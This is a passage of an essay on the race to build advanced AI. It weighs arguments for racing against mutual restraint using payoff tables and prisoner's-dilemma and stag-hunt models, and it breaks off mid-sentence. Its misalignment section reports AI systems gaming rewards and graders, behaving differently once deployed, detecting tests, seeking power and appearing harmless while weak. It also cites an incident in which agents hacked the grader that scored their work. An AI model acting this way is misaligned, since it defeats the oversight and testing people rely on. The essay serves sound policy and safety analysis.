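# Racing for control of advanced AI: how it raises misalignment risk and what it costs every side

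## The contest for advanced AI and the ways it can end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. A superintelligence would far surpass them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies openly aim to build such systems. Governments have begun to treat the goal as a matter of national power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. President Trump's view is "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as reported by Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

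A faction in this contest is any company, state or ideological movement that wants advanced AI to serve its own values or interests. Its prize is what it expects to gain if an AI that serves those values comes first. A faction can often improve its odds by spending less time on safety, but its rivals can do the same. When they all do, none of them improves its odds much, and the AI that comes first is more likely to serve no human values at all.

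### Why coming first might settle the matter

In most technologies, a lead of a few months is worth some market share. Some people expect that a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's test of whether the holder's lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

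Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that the danger of a decisive military lead comes from AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems can design better successors, which can design better ones again, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. A state that enters it a few months early may be many technological generations ahead until its rivals start explosions of their own. A lead of one generation would probably not be enough to overwhelm a rival, but a lead of many might let a state safely disarm even a nuclear-armed one. Drones and other automated weapons would not produce such a lead, they argued, because a country slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

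The value of a lead therefore depends on how much AI speeds up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI keeps scaling with no agreement to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. The United States had a similar lead when it built the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, six months equal fifty years, roughly the time from 1895, before the first airplane, to the bombing of Hiroshima. AI seems to have begun speeding up its own development, though how large the effect will become is uncertain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,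 wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Specialists dispute whether any of this would yield a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that by the time a leader has AI that might overwhelm today's systems, its rival will have better systems too, perhaps only slightly behind the leader's. The rival could also sabotage the project or steal the leader's model, and current cybersecurity cannot prevent theft by a state. The political scientist James Fearon, as reported by Rendall and colleagues, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. Mateusz argues from the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq that superior power often fails to produce the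 political result its owner wants. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

If advanced AI offers no decisive advantage, the argument about racing weakens. A faction that came second would keep much of what it values, so there would be less reason to take risks to come first. Governments could still start a race if they mistakenly believed a decisive advantage was available. Mateusz also points out that an AI might be capable of taking over or wrecking civilization even if no country could reliably use it to turn the world order in its favor.

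### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This does not require malice. Developers shape a modern system's goals through training rather than writing them into its code. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward behavior that looks like what they want, but the reward only approximates their real aim. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A capable system may find an unintended way to collect the reward. It may also behave well throughout training and then act differently in use, because many different goals would produce the same good behavior in training and nobody can see which one it has. Tests miss some of these problems because the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested.

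An AI system with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe by gaining power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and protection against being switched off, so a misaligned system may have reason to seek both. It may also have reason to look harmless while it is weak, which is why Shulman and Armstrong doubted that good behavior in safety tests would show much about whether a system is safe.

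Amodei describes a recent case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same inclinations. It is unclear how likely such a swarm would be to end human control. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Incidents since then are stronger evidence that misalignment happens than that it would lead to a takeover.

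### Four endings and a gamble

From one faction's point of view, the contest can end in four ways. The scores in the table are invented and range from 0 for the worst ending to 100 for the best.

| Ending | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Own values prevail | An AI that serves the faction comes first and works as intended | 100 |
| A rival's values prevail | An AI that serves a rival comes first and works as intended | 20 |
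| Shared control | No faction dominates, and several have a say in what AI does | 60 |
| Disaster | A misaligned AI takes control, and no faction's values prevail | 0 |

The faction that finishes first in the race for advanced AI may not see its values prevail. If its system is misaligned, it will have caused a disaster for itself as much as for its rivals.

Factions would differ most on the score they give a rival's victory. An AI company might put a competitor's success at 90. A government that regards defeat as the end of everything would put it close to 0. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about that attitude from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials reasoning in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

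A risky course can be compared with a safe one by its expected value, which is the sum of each ending's score multiplied by its probability. Suppose two equally matched factions race, a coin toss decides whose AI comes first, and there is no danger of misalignment. Each faction's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, the same as it would get from shared control on the scores above. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the race ends in disaster, whoever is ahead, each faction's expected value falls to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54.

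In an ordinary contest, such as two candidates fighting over a seat or two armies over a province, one side's loss is the other's gain, so their scores add up to the same total however it ends. In the example, the total is 120 if either faction wins (100 + 20) or if they share (60 + 60), but 0 in a disaster. A faction that raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points therefore lowers the expected total without gaining anything from its rival's loss. Even bitter enemies have a common interest in avoiding disaster, because it would end both sides' hopes of winning.

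### What safety costs in speed

Acting on that common interest would be easy if work on safety did not reduce speed or capability. The assumption that it does is called the safety-performance tradeoff, and testing before a release is the clearest example. OpenAI tested its GPT-4 model for six months before releasing it in 2023. Two years later it gave testers only days with o3, a newer and more powerful model, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* thought this was the time to be more cautious. The account comes from unnamed insiders, and a short test does not make a model dangerous, but cutting months of testing helps a company keep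 up with its competitors.

In November 2026, Anthropic instead delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. In it, Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (six weeks is half of a three-month lead) and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

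Computing power matters as well as calendar time. More of it lets developers run AI systems faster or in greater numbers, which speeds up research but, as Shulman and Armstrong observed, makes it infeasible for people to supervise the work in detail. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice between speed and caution. *Information Hazards in AI Races* recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, and the work went on. A more formal analysis later confirmed their answer, but as Shulman and Armstrong remark, it came after the first tests, too late to protect anyone.

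The tradeoff is an assumption and may not always hold. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that it described the field well. Customers may reward companies for careful conduct, and if AI develops as something that works closely with people, safety and capability could reinforce each other. Amodei makes a related claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that when recruits choose a company for its responsible practices, its competitors tend to copy them. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and the sums involved suggest why. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that the leading developers must outpace competitors to earn it back.

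### From Shulman to Bostrom

Before there was much of an AI race to observe, some writers wanted regulation to slow the field and gain time for safety. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rule, and pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) explains how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

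Shulman's 2011 work with Armstrong set out how AI differs from nuclear weapons. A small research lead might turn into an enormous military one. The danger of an accident arises while AI is being developed, before anyone deploys it as a weapon. Inspectors would also have a harder job, since AI research needs skilled people and computers, while a bomb needs rare materials and conspicuous equipment. States would thus have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but more trouble getting it. Without a treaty, Shulman and Armstrong argued, states would be pushed toward taking more risk, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of coming first would go to the winner. The powers that thought the risk was lowest, or cared least about it, would be the most likely to take the lead.

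Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wider public in 2014. He wrote that if several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, a "race dynamic" may set in, with every side giving up safety for a better chance of winning. He modeled a team's performance as its capability minus a penalty for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28* corrects this account by noting that precautions also benefit the winner. If they didn't, no team would take any, even without rivals. A team that ignores safety may take over a world that is worth nothing, so it would often do better with a smaller chance at a more valuable prize. Competition therefore need not drive safety to zero, though it can leave less of it than the competitors themselves would want. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculate how much less in a formal model.

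### Three positions

Advice to a faction takes three broad forms. The first is to try to win. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, urges the democracies to stay ahead, arguing that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". The second is for rivals to hold back together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defends this position, arguing that under some conditions a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. The third is to share control by agreeing in advance who will have a say over advanced AI and who will benefit from it, so that less depends on who develops it first.

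Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for an international slowdown deal with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

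## The case for trying to win

Two of the fullest arguments for winning the race come from people who take misalignment seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

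The US government has since taken a similar position. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Four arguments support this view, and each depends on different assumptions.

### A rival will build it anyway

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. On this view, a faction that holds back alone changes who wins without making anyone safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said in September 2026 that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, as Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

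*Against racing to AGI* assigns numbers to the case for racing before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side scores higher by racing whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

The argument assumes that the rival will move at nearly the same speed whatever the faction does. Aschenbrenner thought China could move that fast. It could already make adequate chips, and it could steal American algorithms. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. But he was describing what China could do "if and when" its leaders recognized the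 importance of AGI, and he wrote before any such effort was visible.

American conduct could therefore influence the Chinese decision. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) goes further, arguing that Aschenbrenner's account of a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes.

Anthropic's own account of Chinese AI also raises doubts about "nearly as fast". Its paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The paper argues that Chinese developers stay within months of the American frontier partly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and partly through distillation, which means training their models on American models' answers. A rival that depends on copying would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. It might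 still catch up, but to overtake the leader it would need more chips and its own discoveries.

### Losing could be permanent

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would remove this limit. Robotic soldiers and police could be perfectly obedient, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent. A dictatorship equipped this way might never fall. In his 2024 essay, Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate".

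Such a regime might also conquer its rivals. Aschenbrenner points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

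This argument assumes that AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, which many specialists doubt. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. A democracy that fell behind in such a contest might still recover. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks why a lead in AI models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh them all.

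A faction should accept much more risk of disaster when defeat would be very bad than when it would be nearly as good as victory. In the invented scores used earlier, the faction's own victory scores 100, a rival's scores 20 and disaster scores 0. Suppose that holding back hands the rival a safe victory, while racing gives each side an even chance of winning if disaster is avoided. Racing without disaster then scores 60 on average, so racing is the better choice unless it brings a risk of disaster above two in three. If the rival's victory scored 90, the limit would be about one in twenty.

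But fear of defeat does not by itself favor racing, because a race can be lost. If the rival's victory scored 0, an even race with no risk of misalignment would be worth 50 to the faction, less than the 60 it would get from shared control. To justify an even race, a faction must also believe that it cannot get a settlement. Aschenbrenner was less certain about how bad defeat would be than his language suggests. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese leaders' intentions, and that they might behave responsibly even with superintelligence.

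### A lead buys time for safety

Someone who worries mainly about misalignment can also want to be ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China doing the same. With a two-year lead, it could use part of the lead for safety, perhaps by stopping for six months at a critical point or devoting much of its computing power to alignment research. Amodei made the same argument in January 2026, writing of a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully.

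Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that in a close contest, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules. It also thinks Chinese developers, with whom it competes, are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse and openness, though, and are weak evidence of which country's systems would be more likely to escape control.

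Being ahead may matter for alignment research in particular. *Against racing to AGI* presents its opponents' argument that researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them, and may be able to use them as research assistants. If so, six months of safety work at the frontier could be worth more than six months of it years earlier. In the formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team also takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

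All this is a reason to value a lead that a faction already has. Speeding up to gain or widen one is different, because the faction skips safety work now in the hope of doing it later. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and skips six months of testing to double its lead. If the rival also skips six months of testing, the lead is still six months and both have lost the testing. If the rival does not respond, the leader can do the testing it skipped, but that returns its lead to six months, so it has gained something only if testing is more useful later than it would have been earlier.

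Amodei and Anthropic would rather widen the lead by slowing China down, mainly through controls on chip exports. This does not require American companies to cut their own precautions, but China may still react. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state facing a decisive military disadvantage must either keep pace or try to disrupt the other side's project, by sabotage or even a limited attack. They think a race can avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival does not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win. A rival that does not understand the stakes would contradict the reasons for racing, and secrecy is hard to imagine at the necessary scale. A rival will believe it can win only if the contest is close, which a comfortable lead is supposed to prevent.

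Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Anthropic likewise thinks talks on safety are most promising when the United States has a large lead.

China's public reaction has so far been hostile. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development but also asked Washington to withhold chips and chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). An editorial is weak evidence of what Beijing would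 accept in private, but this one gives no sign that pressure is making China more willing to cooperate.

A leader must also be willing to slow down and give up some of its lead. When a reporter asked Trump that month whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that winning would help address the risks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead lets the leader pause without falling behind, whereas Trump gave the lead as a reason not to pause.

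### Nobody could enforce an agreement

Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the others to do the same.

Amodei compared this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement to have almost no weapons, or one made while technology is changing rapidly, is much less stable because a secret crash program could overtake everyone else. He put AI in that category. He also saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" that could persuade authoritarian states to stop.

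The argument holds only if cheating is hard to detect and quickly gives the cheater an advantage. Katzke and Futerman dispute that it would be hard to detect. They argue that inspection has worked in the past when a weapon was easy to distinguish from civilian technology and was not integrated into the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That seems optimistic now that the most advanced models are commercial products. Chips may be easier to monitor. Amodei thinks export controls work because advanced chips are scarce and few companies can make them, and the same scarcity would help inspectors. But Anthropic reports that American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, so existing controls have serious gaps.

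Those who want to win would also eventually need an enforceable agreement. Aschenbrenner's plan ends with rules against the spread of superintelligence, and Amodei's entente ends with adversaries giving up the contest in return for benefits. China would have to trust the United States to keep its promises after gaining overwhelming military superiority. Winning first would make it easier for the United States to punish cheating, but harder for China to do so.

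### Being sure of one's own values

The four arguments are most persuasive to a faction convinced that its values are correct. It sees its own victory as the best outcome for everyone and may feel obliged to take large risks to win. Amodei, for example, describes, without fully endorsing, the view that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists.

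Being convinced by this case does not make an AI system safe, however. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects Amodei's strategy for reasons he intends to apply whatever a person's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The other side may be just as convinced. A Chinese official could argue that the Americans will build superintelligence anyway, that an "eternal 1991" would be permanent, that China needs a lead so it can be careful, and that nobody can make Washington keep a treaty.

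A faction that admits its values may be wrong has less reason to gamble. Suppose it wants the right values to prevail, whoever holds them, and thinks there is a 70% chance that its own are right and a 30% chance that its rival's are. On the earlier scores, its own victory is now worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, the rival's is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44, and disaster is still worth 0. If holding back would let the rival win safely, the highest risk of disaster worth accepting in an even race falls from 67% to 27%. Doubt does not lower this limit for a faction that wants its values to prevail simply because they are its own.

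Aschenbrenner supports democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and wants to protect experimentation, competition and the ability to correct mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end all of these, so a person can be unsure about values and still badly want to prevent one.

But a victorious democracy might end them as well. Aschenbrenner warned that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and lock in a plan for humanity. Amodei worries about democracies with advanced AI more than any other actor except the Chinese Communist Party, because AI would let a few people do what once took the cooperation of thousands. He wants firm limits on how democratic governments use it, including bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks would survive such a concentration of power,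 particularly if the project had been hurried and secret. Someone who values democracy for its ability to correct mistakes therefore has to ask whether a democracy would keep that ability after winning.

### Who has changed position

In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a path to "slight moderation". By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google supported a coordinated slowdown the same weekend, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Altman, like Amodei, had argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states. Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks continued to defend minimal regulation.

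Amodei changed his mind more about speed than about who should lead. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he thought the United States could slow down, but not so much that China would catch up. The Chinese experts Qi quotes saw little difference between the two American camps, since both wanted to contain China.

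## The case that holding back serves each side's own interest

People who race may be wrong about what racing will get them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before an enemy does the same. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities' haste shows that they want the horses, but it isn't evidence of what is inside.

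The case for holding back together starts from this distinction between what factions do and what serves them. The argument is that even a faction that cares only about its own power and survival should hold back if it can expect its rivals to do the same. The faction would not have to put humanity's interests ahead of its own, or stop while its rivals continue.

### What the reasons for racing imply

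Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs that would lead a state to race: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race threatens what the racers want to protect.

One threat is war, since a rival might attack a project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a country's nuclear forces would remove its main protection, so the country might risk an attack in the hope that the war would stay limited. Tighter security would not solve the problem, because rivals have more reason to attack a project whose secrets they can't get. If the secrets do leak, rivals keep up and the project gains no decisive lead.

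A state that believes AI could give it a decisive advantage should also worry more about losing control of that AI. To dominate its rivals, the winning system would have to overcome whatever AI they have by then as well as their armies. Katzke and Futerman think this is plausible mainly if AI improves extremely quickly, since rivals would notice a leader pulling away slowly and could copy or disrupt its work. But the faster AI improves, the less time researchers have to find new ways of controlling it. And a system that could defeat every other military could also defeat the military of the country that built it.

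Even a superintelligence that people could control would concentrate power at home and make a coup far more likely. This is a weaker argument from self-interest than the other two, because a president or company chief who expected to hold that power might see it as a reason to race. But it should worry the legislators, generals and voters who would lose influence.

### How likely a race is to cause a war

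Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a state that could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

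Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction would be less likely to attack, but they would also have little reason to race for it, so their doubt is not an argument for racing. Doubt about whether an attack would work is more serious, because it applies even to leaders who understand the stakes.

A race could also lead to war less directly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two rivals may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that many already fear could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles. A state that merely believed its rival could do this might launch its own weapons on an ambiguous warning. Automated military decisions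 would also leave leaders less time to use the hotline.

Some of these dangers come from military AI in general and would exist without a race to superintelligence. AI might also reduce the risk of war by helping inspectors monitor arms agreements or by correcting leaders' misjudgments. The added risk of war is a further drawback of racing, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large it is.

### Risks, benefits and alternatives

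*Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favor racing underestimate its risks. Even a winner with an aligned AI would not be safe. A small group could seize the system and misuse it. Rapid changes could damage one institution after another until society could no longer recover. Competition could also lead people to hand AI more and more decisions until they could not take them back. Solving these problems requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create however quickly the technology advances.

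Racing would also make safety research less useful. The paper uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of AI that a developer can handle, while other research raises the level that it has. The developer needs to stop when its AI is about to exceed the level it can handle. Tests for deception or dangerous abilities can show when that point has come, but they help little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

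A race would also leave researchers less time to study AI systems. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before the next replaces it. This matters even if alignment research depends on having very capable systems, as some supporters of racing believe. AI systems could make up for some of the lost time by doing safety research, but only if developers in a close race use them for that instead of to speed up development.

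According to the paper, a small lead probably would not bring a decisive advantage, so the expected benefit of winning is smaller. An intelligence explosion could produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the leading system.

The paper starts with the prisoner's dilemma from the case for racing and revises it in three steps to show how these arguments change the choice. The scores are for one side, and only their order matters.

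| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks alone do not change the advice, because a side still gains by racing when the other holds back (4 instead of 3). The next step removes that gain, but racing still never leaves a side worse off. The last step turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. The result therefore depends on cooperation having benefits of its own, such as shared safety research and less military tension. The paper lowers the score when both sides race because of the risk of catastrophe. It could have relied less on the benefits of cooperation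 if it had also lowered the score for a side that races alone, since that side could also lose control of its AI.

The paper also discusses deterrence as an alternative to racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This might gain time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large, vulnerable data centers. If projects also became hard to sabotage, missiles might be the only credible threat left. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about deterrence and favors cooperation.

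Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. He models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

### How much danger changes the game

A simple calculation shows when the chance of disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two factions each decide whether to build a very powerful AI. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters. With probability p, that AI causes a disaster and each faction loses D. Otherwise it works as intended, and its builder gains W while the rival loses W. The table gives one faction's expected payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

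| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Faction holds back | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Faction builds | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If the rival builds, the faction does better by building as well. The danger is the same either way, and building gives it an even chance of winning. If the rival holds back, the faction gains by building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which is the same as

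p < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if disaster is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose each faction values winning at 10 points and disaster at −90. If the risk of disaster is 5 percent, a faction that builds alone can expect to gain 5 points (9.5 − 4.5), so it is tempted to break an agreement to hold back. If the risk is 20 percent, it can expect to lose 10 points (8 − 18). At that higher risk, neither faction has a reason to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep.

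The threshold concerns what a faction does when its rival is not building, so it does not depend on how bad losing to the rival would be. Fear of defeat, which is central to the case for trying to win, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse defeat would be, the more a faction must trust its rival before holding back. At a 20 percent risk, with the values above, a faction should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will. If defeat were twice as bad, that chance would have to be about 55 percent.

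A second project may also add to the danger, for example if the loser's AI could escape control too. Suppose one project carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and two together carry more than 20 percent. With the same values for winning and disaster, a faction would do better to hold back even if its rival went ahead.

### What holding back is worth

The calculation sets the value of mutual restraint at 0, so W measures how much better victory is than restraint, and D measures how much worse disaster is. The threshold therefore depends on how good restraint is. On the earlier scale, where disaster scores 0 and a faction's own victory scores 100, restraint must score 90 for disaster to be 9 times as bad as winning is good, which gives a threshold of 10 percent. If restraint scores 60, the threshold is 40 percent.

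That may be reasonable for a government that wants to keep its country safe and prosperous, but less so for someone who hopes that a friendly superintelligence would use the resources of many galaxies to create good lives. Compared with that future, a world that never built such an AI might score only 1, and the threshold would be 99 percent. A leader who hoped that AI would cure aging within their lifetime might also give restraint a low score. People with such values may gain more from winning than they would lose from disaster, so even a large risk may not justify giving up advanced AI forever.

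But holding back need not be permanent. Suppose the factions wait and later build AI under shared control, which is worth 60 points if it goes well. If building alone now carries a 50 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 50 points. Waiting is better if it brings the later risk below about 17 percent, since 0.83 × 60 is roughly 50. If the risk stays at 50 percent, waiting is worth only 30 points, and each faction would rather build now while the other waits. Someone with very ambitious hopes for AI can therefore support a pause, but only if it will be used to make AI safer, while someone content with the world as it is can support a pause even if it won't be used that way.

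### If someone will build it anyway

In two formal models, somebody will build advanced AI whatever the rivals decide, so holding back means proceeding more carefully. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study two countries that each choose a normal pace or a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either speeds up, both lose an amount, c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

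If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a smaller chance, x. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the harm each country suffers from speeding up is greater than the advantage of speeding up alone, the countries face a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose coming first is worth 100 points, coming second is worth 20, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. The advantage is then 0.25 × 80 = 20 points, so the harm to each country must exceed 20 points. Narrowing the gap between first and second place lowers this threshold.

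In this model, a country always wants to speed up if it expects its rival to, because both are then harmed whether or not it does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a different result by making the danger depend on how careful the winner is. Each of two states can race or "pause", meaning here that it develops superintelligence with maximum caution. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a pausing state that wins has none. A safe victory is worth 1. In the harshest version, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −C.

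If the states are equally capable and luck plays a small part, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The model's formulas then give three results:

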